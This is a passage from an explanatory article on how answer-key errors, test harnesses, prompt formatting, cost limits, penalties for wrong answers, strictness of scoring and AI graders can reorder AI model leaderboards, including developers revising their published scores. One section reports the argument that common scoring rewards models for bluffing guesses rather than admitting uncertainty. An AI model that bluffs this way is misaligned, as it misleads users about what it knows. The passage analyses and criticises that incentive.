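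| Case 1: neither model matches the wrong key | 60 + 0 = 60 | 56 + 0 = 56 | A |
| Case 2: B matches the wrong key 8 times | 60 + 0 = 60 | 56 + 8 = 64 | B |

In case 1, the errors lower both scores equally, so A keeps its 4-point lead. In case 2, B gains 8 undeserved points and overtakes A. The order reverses whenever B's advantage on the faulty questions is larger than A's lead on the sound ones. B might match a wrong key because it memorized the answers, or because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

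### Audits that changed the order

Even a few faults can reorder a crowded leaderboard. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that wrong fixes could pass the original tests on 26 of the 500 tasks. They also repaired the program that reads the test results, and the two changes together altered the ranks of 11 entries, about a quarter of the leaderboard. Amazon's coding agent went from sole first place to a tie with the previous runner-up.

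Errors usually matter more when they affect a larger share of the test. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 image-recognition models. Removing the mislabeled images hardly changed the overall ranking, but correcting the labels drastically changed how the models ranked on those images.

BIRD tests how well systems turn plain-English questions into database queries, but about half of its questions had errors. One question is about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but its reference query also counts kindergarten. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, sampled 100 questions at random, corrected 48 of them and retested 16 systems that combine a language model with other software. The table shows six of the largest changes in their results.

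| System | Rank before corrections | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The average system moved five places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, largely because the old key had marked its correct queries wrong. For several questions, the people who wrote the key had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, made the same mistake on two of those questions and had received credit for it, as model B does in case 2. Its score fell from 56% to 52%.

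Corrections to the answer key explain only part of the reordering. Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 questions, many of them ambiguous, so some of the questions were different the second time. A score near 80% on 100 questions also has a standard error of 4 points, so the new order could change again on a larger corrected set.

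## MMLU and ARC-AGI-3: the same test run in different ways

Two testers can give the same models the same valid questions, use the same answer key, and still rank the models differently if they use different harnesses. In 2023, the choice of harness changed which model ranked first on one of the most popular leaderboards.

### Three ways to read one answer

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there on the multiple-choice test MMLU than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) traced the gap to the software used to run the test. Meta had adapted the original program by MMLU's creators at Berkeley, while the leaderboard used a program from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Stanford's HELM had a third version of the test software.

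All three programs show the model five solved examples and then a question with four lettered options. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and each program uses those probabilities differently. One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. Option A, the correct one, names a transporter called GLUT4, and option B is "only in the presence of insulin."

Suppose a model gives "The" a 40% probability of being the next token, "A" 25%, "B" 20%, and any other token less. Suppose also that after the letter, it gives the rest of option A a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rest of option B, a more ordinary phrase, 1 in 100.

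| Program | What it compares | Outcome | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The four letters | A (25%) beats B (20%) | Yes |
| HELM | Every possible next token | "The" (40%) wins | No |
| EleutherAI, January 2023 version | Each letter together with its full text | B (0.2%) beats A (0.025%) | No |

The EleutherAI method can also divide each option's log probability by the option's length, so that long options are not at a disadvantage.

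Hugging Face ran all three programs on eight models. The table shows the scores of six of them, in percent.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B in the original program and 3.9 points lower in EleutherAI's. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B also swapped places. HELM and EleutherAI's program ordered only 3 of the 28 pairs among the eight models differently (a Kendall's tau of 0.79), but one of those pairs included the top-ranked model.

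Comparing whole answers also narrowed the gap between models' scores. GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B did little better than random guessing (25%) when they had to pick a letter, but reached 33% to 35% when the program compared full answers. LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower with full answers. A plausible reason is that weak models could not use the lettered format but still assigned somewhat higher probability to the correct text, while the wording of each option added noise to strong models' scores.

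The prompts mattered too. With identical prompts, any answer marked correct under HELM's rule would also be correct under the original rule, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. But Falcon-40B scored 1.3 points higher in HELM, so something else in the program must have helped it, perhaps the word "Question:", which HELM puts before each question and the original does not.

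EleutherAI's contributors changed their program to match the original MMLU code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. That made its scores comparable with published ones, but it didn't settle which method is best. Comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters may help weak models too much, because it rules out all but three wrong replies. Developers of closed models also don't always reveal those probabilities.

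### The character between two examples

Even when the same program tests every model, small details of the prompt can change the ranking. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates one solved example from the next, trying 30 characters, including commas, hash signs and line breaks.

| Model | Gap between best and worst character on MMLU, in points |
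|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 |

The researchers could make any model they ranked come first by choosing the character. Larger models were no less sensitive to this choice. On a test of common sense, the gap in scores was 29 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

These gaps are between the highest and lowest scores, so a single bad choice of character can produce one. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%. Without the question mark, the average is about 71% and the standard deviation falls from 8.8 points to about 6, which is still more than many models' lead over the next-ranked model.

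Telling Qwen in the prompt which character separates the examples raised its score by 14.2 points. Line breaks and exclamation marks worked well as separators for most models, even when the prompt didn't identify them. Using the same separator for every model makes the conditions equal, but it can still suit one model better than another.

### Answers that never reach the grader

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so a harness has to find the answer in a longer text. The September 2026 audit *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* examined how eight cybersecurity benchmarks do this. It covered 48,662 questions and 10 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four models built for security work.

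The researchers found 15 kinds of fault. One benchmark, RedSage-Bench, ends a model's reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so the program received an empty answer and marked it wrong. When the researchers let the model finish and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer, Qwen3.6's score rose by 85.9 points.

They also tested answer extraction on its own by saving the models' replies and extracting the answers again with different rules. The choice of rule changed the scores of eight of the 10 models. The median difference was 1.3 points, but the largest was 79.7. An extraction fault can be easy to miss because most scores look normal, yet it can put a capable model at the bottom of the list.

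The researchers then built a common harness that standardized prompts, length limits and scoring where the benchmarks allowed it, and used an AI model to read the answers. Nine of the 10 models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Each model had eight chances to move that far, one per benchmark, and a small change in score can be enough when models are closely matched. The common harness also involves debatable choices, such as giving no partial credit.

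Strict extraction tests whether a model follows a required format, a skill that none of the eight benchmarks claims to measure. A tester could still defend it for software that passes a model's output straight to another program, where following the format is part of the job.

### What Astra could remember

Tests of agents depend even more on the harness, because a model takes many steps and may lose information between them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of grid-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, infer the goal and plan its moves. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with the median for people who completed the level. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set this baseline.

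When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the foundation tested it in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features from the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations into summaries (compaction).

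ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at every effort setting. The table rounds the costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
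| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Across effort levels, scores varied by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences as small as 3 points may be luck.

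Higher effort made the Provider Adapter runs cheaper, probably because Astra understood the games sooner and needed fewer moves. At maximum effort in that harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

OpenAI's launch post listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and explained in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW reported that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and acknowledged that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without saying so. Astra led Sol by 55 points in the Standard harness, compared with 92 in OpenAI's table. Astra came first either way, but readers of the table would have greatly overestimated the improvement from Sol to Astra.

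### A common harness or the developer's own

The argument over harnesses had begun before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two ways the official harness lowered Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time, and it deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one-sixth as many output tokens.

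OpenAI's result reversed the order of Opus 5 and Sol. Opus had beaten Sol by 30.2% to 7.8% in the official test, but Sol's new score of 38.3% was 8 points above Opus's. The comparison was unfair because Sol's new score came from the public games and Opus's from a separate set that ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize had tested Opus only at the high effort setting because the testing window was short. Opus might also have improved with different settings. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness in which the same model cleared every level.

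ARC Prize had chosen a common harness to test the model separately from the skill of the people who build software around it. A test with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, supports that choice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness made by hand for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game, where the harness's strategy was useless.

OpenAI's settings were different because they contained nothing about the puzzles and any customer could turn them on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but allowed general features available to all users. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" but thought using different settings for different developers' models was acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

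That seems right for a customer, who will normally use the model with its memory features on. The common harness removes those features, so it doesn't test the product as customers normally use it. It is still useful because it measures whether a model can identify what is worth writing down without help, and it keeps a developer from raising its rank through better software alone. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

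A reader still has to check which harness produced a given number. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter result, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%. Sonnet is 27 points behind that GPT-6 score but 10 points ahead of GPT-6's score in the Standard harness. By November, the choice of harness mattered less at the top of the list, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97% and the benchmark was close to saturated.

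The harness does not always matter this much. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra led Sol by 19 points both in a minimal common harness and in OpenAI's coding tool. When scores are close, however, small changes in setup can change the ranking. On the main version of FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI's launch post lists Astra at 53.3%, Opus 5 at 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 53.5%. Astra had received an extra instruction to avoid unnecessary tests and follow each project's conventions, similar to one OpenAI includes in its coding tool. OpenAI says it did not optimize the instruction for the test, but even a half-point effect on Astra's score could have changed the order.

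### How a spending limit changes the winner

After fixing the harness, a tester still has to choose an effort setting. Artificial Analysis reports these scores and average costs per task on version 5 of the Intelligence Index for Claude Opus 5.5 at two effort settings and for its closest rivals at maximum effort.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
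| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

GPT-6.1 Sol came within 4 points of Opus at about an eighth of the cost. A customer with 1,000 such tasks would pay about $10,040 for Opus and $1,270 for Sol. The extra $8,770 may be worth paying if a failed task is expensive, as it might be in legal work, but hard to justify if a person can quickly spot and redo the failures.

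Suppose a leaderboard chose its winner from these four results and excluded any that cost too much.

| Limit per task | Winner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 |
| $7 | GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 |
| $2 | GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 |
| $1 | Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 |

Opus wins under the highest and lowest cost limits but loses under those in between. Adding more models and settings would probably change the winner under some limits. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra was among the ten highest-scoring models and cost $0.96 per task at maximum effort, so it would probably beat Opus under the $1 limit.

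Setting every model to "low" would not give them all the same budget, because each developer defines its own settings. The gap between Sol's highest and lowest scores across settings also grew from 10 points on version 4.3 to 20 on version 5, which put its lowest score on the new version at about 35, level with Opus at low effort. Opus's 3-point lead at maximum effort is weak evidence of which model is better for a customer who needs quick, cheap answers.

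A spending limit can also decide whether a model appears at all. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run on its unpublished evaluation set to $10,000, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* give the same limit for the systems shown. All 12 of Astra's runs cost more, but ARC Prize published the results. With a limit of $20,000, Astra would have had four scores above 98% from the Provider Adapter and none from the Standard harness.

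### OpenAI's changes to its launch tables

Developers make the same choices when they test their own models, and readers rarely see the results that developers leave out. OpenAI's launch post for Astra was an exception, because the Internet Archive saved several versions of it. Forlini compared them for Fortune and found that five metrics had changed within hours of publication on September 3. Some changed again the next day.

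The table combines Forlini's findings with the figures in a later copy of the post. All numbers are percentages.

| Result | First version | Later on September 3 | September 4 | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 | 87.8 |
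| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 | 83 |
| Recent ExploitBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |

Halving Astra's hallucination rate made it look almost five times better than Sol, up from about three times in the original figures. Astra stayed first in mathematics, but the order behind it changed repeatedly. Fable 5.1 began almost 5 points ahead of Sol, fell 2.5 behind, drew level the next day and ended almost 5 ahead again. This tier has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points, and the largest change to Fable's score amounts to four problems.

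Some edits favored other models over Astra. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. Fable 5's FrontierMath score also rose from 87.8% to 90.2% between two later copies of the post.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that scores on most tests vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was also unsurprised by late changes, because developers are often still adjusting the model and the software around it in the last days before a launch.

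Normal variation could explain why two runs gave different hallucination rates, but not why OpenAI replaced one rate with the other and then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, noted that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that better numbers help its marketing. They also found that OpenAI's technical documentation did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders cannot judge how much its result should vary.

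Another source of bias is that the post's scores are "the maximum at any effort," according to its small print, so OpenAI can test several settings and report the best. If five settings each had a true score of 60%, and luck moved each measured score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the five would average about 63.5%. A model measured at only one setting, like Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, would not have its score raised in this way.

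Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score may be an example of this selection. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch listed 98.6%, and the published post listed 99.9%. ARC Prize reported both scores for Astra in the Provider Adapter, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the setting that scored higher.

The ExploitBench figures, which measure how often a model can exploit recent browser flaws, depended on a turn limit in the test harness. OpenAI told Forlini that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers could not buy, and that it was considering going back to 5.5%. The later post restored 5.5% but attributed it to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers would not face. Sol had scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

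Chen wants companies to explain what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI does this for ExploitBench in a footnote about the turn limit, but the post has no such note for the changes to Fable 5.1's mathematics score.

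## AA-Omniscience: whether a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Testers who run the same questions in the same way can still rank models differently if they score wrong answers differently. Most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, lets a model decline to answer and subtracts points for wrong answers. As a result, the model with the most correct answers has often not ranked first.

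### Three measures of the same answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has an exact answer, such as a date or a number, and the model has no search engine or other tools. The instructions tell the model to be clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer."

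Another AI model sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). If the right answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partially correct. Three measures follow from the counts:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The paper calls the last one the Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis has since renamed the net score. It runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and partial answers and refusals count as zero.

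Suppose models P and Q each take 100 questions.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 40 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Declined | 6 | 50 |
| Accuracy | **54%** | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 87% (40 of 46) | **17%** (10 of 60) |
| Net score | 14 | **30** |

P wins on accuracy and Q wins on the other two measures. P's hallucination rate of 87% is easy to misread because it covers only the 46 questions that P did not answer correctly. P gave 94 answers, and 40 of them, or 43%, were wrong.

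If each wrong answer loses k points, P scores 54 − 40k and Q scores 40 − 10k. They tie when 30k = 14, or k ≈ 0.47. P ranks first if the penalty is smaller than that, and Q ranks first if it is larger.

Jackson and colleagues concede that a one-point penalty is harsh. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested. Even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point, in which case P would score 34 and Q 35.

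### Leaders that changed when errors counted

Real models have produced the same reversal several times.

| Date | Most accurate model | Its net score | Leader on net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 (39%) | About 0 | Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8) |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (57%) | 20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | 43 | GPT-6 Astra, high effort (44) |
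| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (68%) | 46 | Gemini 4 Carbon (54) |

When AA-Omniscience launched in 2025, GPT-5 matched Grok 4's accuracy of 39% but had a hallucination rate of 81%, giving it a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and made far fewer errors. A penalty of about a sixth of a point per wrong answer would have put it ahead of GPT-5. Even the small Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got 16% right, had a higher net score than GPT-5 because it usually declined to answer when it didn't know.

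In April, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-5.5 first on accuracy but third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's two scores imply that it answered 37% of all questions incorrectly. The September reversal is weaker evidence because the page then listed Astra only one point ahead of Fable 5.1, and each model's score has a standard error of about one point even with 6,000 questions.

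The latest reversal, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is much larger. A different model leads on each measure: Fable 5.1 on accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon on hallucination rate, at 4%, and Carbon on net score. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable got 68% right and 22% wrong. The two would tie at a penalty of roughly half a point for each wrong answer, so the milder rule that Jackson and colleagues suggested would not clearly separate them.

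A low hallucination rate is not much use on its own. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question.

### Astra and the weights in Index v5

A model that becomes more cautious usually gives up some right answers, because some of its guesses would have been correct. GPT-6 Astra avoided this. When its hallucination rate fell from GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% to 51%, Artificial Analysis found, its accuracy rose by 4 points. (The hallucination figures that OpenAI edited after the launch come from a different test.)

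Suppose Sol got 55% of the questions right. It would then have got 41% wrong, for a net score of 14. Astra would have got 59% right and 21% wrong, for a net score of 38. Of the 24-point difference, 4 points would come from more right answers and 20 from fewer wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis doesn't use the net score in version 5 of the Intelligence Index. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and non-hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Although accuracy has twice the weight, non-hallucination can decide which model scores higher, because hallucination rates differ far more between models than accuracy does. P would earn 5.4 index points for accuracy and 0.7 for non-hallucination, or 6.1 in total. Q, which declines when unsure, would earn 4.0 and 4.2, or 8.2 in total.

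They can also reward a refusal more than a right answer. For example, a model that answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right earns 6 index points. Its hallucination rate is 100% because it gave a false answer to every question it missed.

| Change to one of the 40 wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Index points | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 40 (100%) | 6.000 | 20 |
| The model declines | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 6.125 | 21 |
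| The model gets it right | 39 of 39 (100%) | 6.100 | 22 |

Admitting ignorance of a fact is worth more than learning it only when a model gets more than half the questions right and almost never declines. Once a model declines often, learning the fact is worth more. The net score never has this problem, because a right answer always scores one point more than a refusal.

### The case for stating the penalty

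*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary scoring leads models to bluff. It compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know someone's birthday should still write down a date, because a 1-in-365 chance of a point is better than none.

The same reasoning applies to a leaderboard. If two models are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher on any test that counts only right answers. Developers who want a high rank therefore have a reason to train their models to guess. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help while the main benchmarks keep rewarding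 guesses.

They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. The model should answer only if it thinks its chance of being right is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so the best strategy is to follow the instruction honestly.

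| Stated threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | What a model that is 60% sure should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | Decline |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 for a wrong answer means that a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, but the instructions don't mention a number. They say that no answer is better than a wrong one, so a model that is 60% sure could reasonably decline, even though answering would raise its score on average. The ranking therefore depends partly on how each model interprets the instruction.

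Suppose P and Q know exactly the same facts, but P attempts 44 more questions, getting 14 right and 30 wrong. P's extra answers are right 32% of the time, so they raise its score if the threshold is below 32% and lower it if the threshold is above that. Without a stated threshold, which model scores higher depends on a penalty neither was told about. A model that knew the threshold could guess like P when the penalty for errors is small and hold back like Q when it is large.

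### Objections to the proposal

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, which varies with the question, the use and the user. They think an arbitrary or even random confidence threshold is acceptable if the instructions state it. Stating the threshold makes the test fair to the models, but the ranking can still depend on which threshold is used. If one model does better at 50% and another at 90%, the leaderboard's designer must pick a threshold or decide how to average the results.

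Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also loses information, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. A date wrong by a day is penalized as much as one wrong by a century. "Sometime in autumn" may be a useful answer to a question about a birthday, but it is neither the exact date nor a refusal. AA-Omniscience has a category for partial answers, but its net score treats them like refusals.

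There is also disagreement about which tests should penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add thresholds to mainstream tests, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis argues in its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail can be useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. This distinction makes sense when a programmer can run the code and easily discard a failure, but it is less convincing when a bug could go unnoticed.

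A penalty also means the test measures both what a model knows and how well it judges its own certainty. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether current models can adjust their answers to a threshold. A low score could therefore come from ignorance or from poor self-assessment, and readers need accuracy and the number of wrong answers reported separately to tell which.

Benchmark scoring can't fully explain why some models guess instead of abstaining so much more often than others. Developers faced the same popular benchmarks in 2025, yet hallucination rates at AA-Omniscience's launch ranged from 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to at least 81%, so their training choices must have mattered too. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in an account that puts much of the responsibility on benchmarks. But the incentive they describe is real, because it follows from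 the arithmetic of the scoring rule.

### When an answer is mostly right

Longer answers raise a similar question, because they can get most things right and one thing wrong. In *GDP.pdf*, Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Surge AI, scores answers to questions about leases, insurance policies and other professional documents. Experts write yes/no criteria for each question, and Surge AI calculates both a partial-credit score and an all-or-nothing score.

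The benchmark ranks models by the all-or-nothing score, to measure what a model can be relied on to get completely right. In one task, the model must list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote changes Mastercard's date and removes it from the top five, so a model that misses the footnote gives a wrong list that looks almost the same as the right one. With partial credit, that list could still score highly.

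But the strict rule can also give a mostly correct answer no credit. In Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Gemini 3.5 Flash's answer to a question about a group of genetic disorders met 10 of 11 criteria but scored zero because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype.

Suppose models R and S each do 10 tasks with 10 criteria per task.

| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that meet all 10 criteria | 3 | 0 |
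| Criteria met on each remaining task | 5 | 9 |
| All-or-nothing score | **30%** | 0% |
| Partial-credit score | 65% | **90%** |

R wins under all-or-nothing scoring because its failures are concentrated in seven tasks, while S makes fewer mistakes but spreads them over every task. Concentration also affects real scores. Surge AI found that GPT-5.5 met 77% of GDP.pdf's criteria and completed 25% of the tasks. With about 13 criteria per task, it would have completed only about 3% if its chance of meeting each criterion had been an independent 77%, so its mistakes were heavily concentrated.

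In the same results, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 25% to 23% under all-or-nothing scoring and trailed it 76.76% to 76.94% under partial credit. Which model came first depended on the scoring rule, but neither gap is large enough to show that one model is better.

The order of three newer Claude models changes more. The table compares Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard with partial-credit scores that Anthropic reported for tests without tools.

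| Model | All-or-nothing (Surge AI) | Partial credit (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | **29.8%** | 82.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% | **85.4%** |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.0% | 83.4% |

Fable 5 goes from first to last. The scoring rule may not be the only cause, because Anthropic also used its own harness and a different AI grader. When Anthropic gave the models tools, Fable 5 came first under partial credit as well, scoring 87.1%.

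Developers also choose which kind of score to publish. For GDP.pdf, Anthropic reported a partial-credit score, while Surge AI notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5.6 Sol's all-or-nothing score, 30.7%. A reader who saw that number next to Fable 5.1's 85.4% would think Fable was far ahead. On Surge AI's leaderboard, which applies the same rule to both models, Sol leads by about 3 points.

The two rules often rank models in the same order. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.1 came first, Opus 5 second and Fable 5 third under both rules in Anthropic's results. But the scores differ widely, especially when tasks have many criteria. On a legal benchmark with a median of 56 criteria per task, Anthropic found that Opus 5 met 93.7% of the criteria but completed only 23.6% of the tasks.

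A lawyer who reviews every draft may prefer the model with the higher partial-credit score, because its drafts have fewer gaps to fix. A company that plans to use the work unchecked needs to know how often the work is complete. Even a complete answer can contain a false statement that no criterion covers, so Artificial Analysis's current version of the legal benchmark also checks each document against its sources. Work that meets every criterion but contains a serious hallucination gets no credit.

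## Arena-Hard and MT-Bench: which AI model does the grading

Many leaderboards use an AI model to grade open-ended answers. Replacing that grader can change the ranking even when the answers stay the same.

### From verdicts to a ranking

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a test of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. For one question, the model has to write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The grader receives the question and one model's answer, and scores the answer out of 10. A model's result is the average of its 160 scores.

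In Arena-Hard, the grader compares two answers instead. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 difficult prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. The grader sees a prompt, the tested model's answer and an answer from a fixed opponent, GPT-4-0314. It first writes its own solution, then picks one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It repeats this with the answers in the opposite order, for a total of 1,000 verdicts per model. AlpacaEval works similarly, with simpler instructions.

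| | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 80, each with a follow-up | 500 | 805 |
| Verdict | Score out of 10 | Preference on a five-point scale | Probability that the model's answer is better |
| Models ranked by | Average score | Win rate against GPT-4-0314 | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |

MT-Bench's scores out of 10 tend to bunch near the top, which makes models harder to tell apart. In a comparison of 20 models, Li and colleagues found that Arena-Hard separated 87% of model pairs with confidence, while MT-Bench separated only 23%. Part of that gap comes from Arena-Hard's larger number of questions.

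### Ten identical runs

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested a common assumption among testers, that a grader will repeat its verdicts if they fix its version and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Four graders on Google's cloud platform marked the same saved answers from 10 models by Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, and repeated every judgment 10 times.

| Grader | Chance that two runs disagree on an Arena-Hard verdict | Same, on AlpacaEval | Average MT-Bench score given |
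|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 7.90 |
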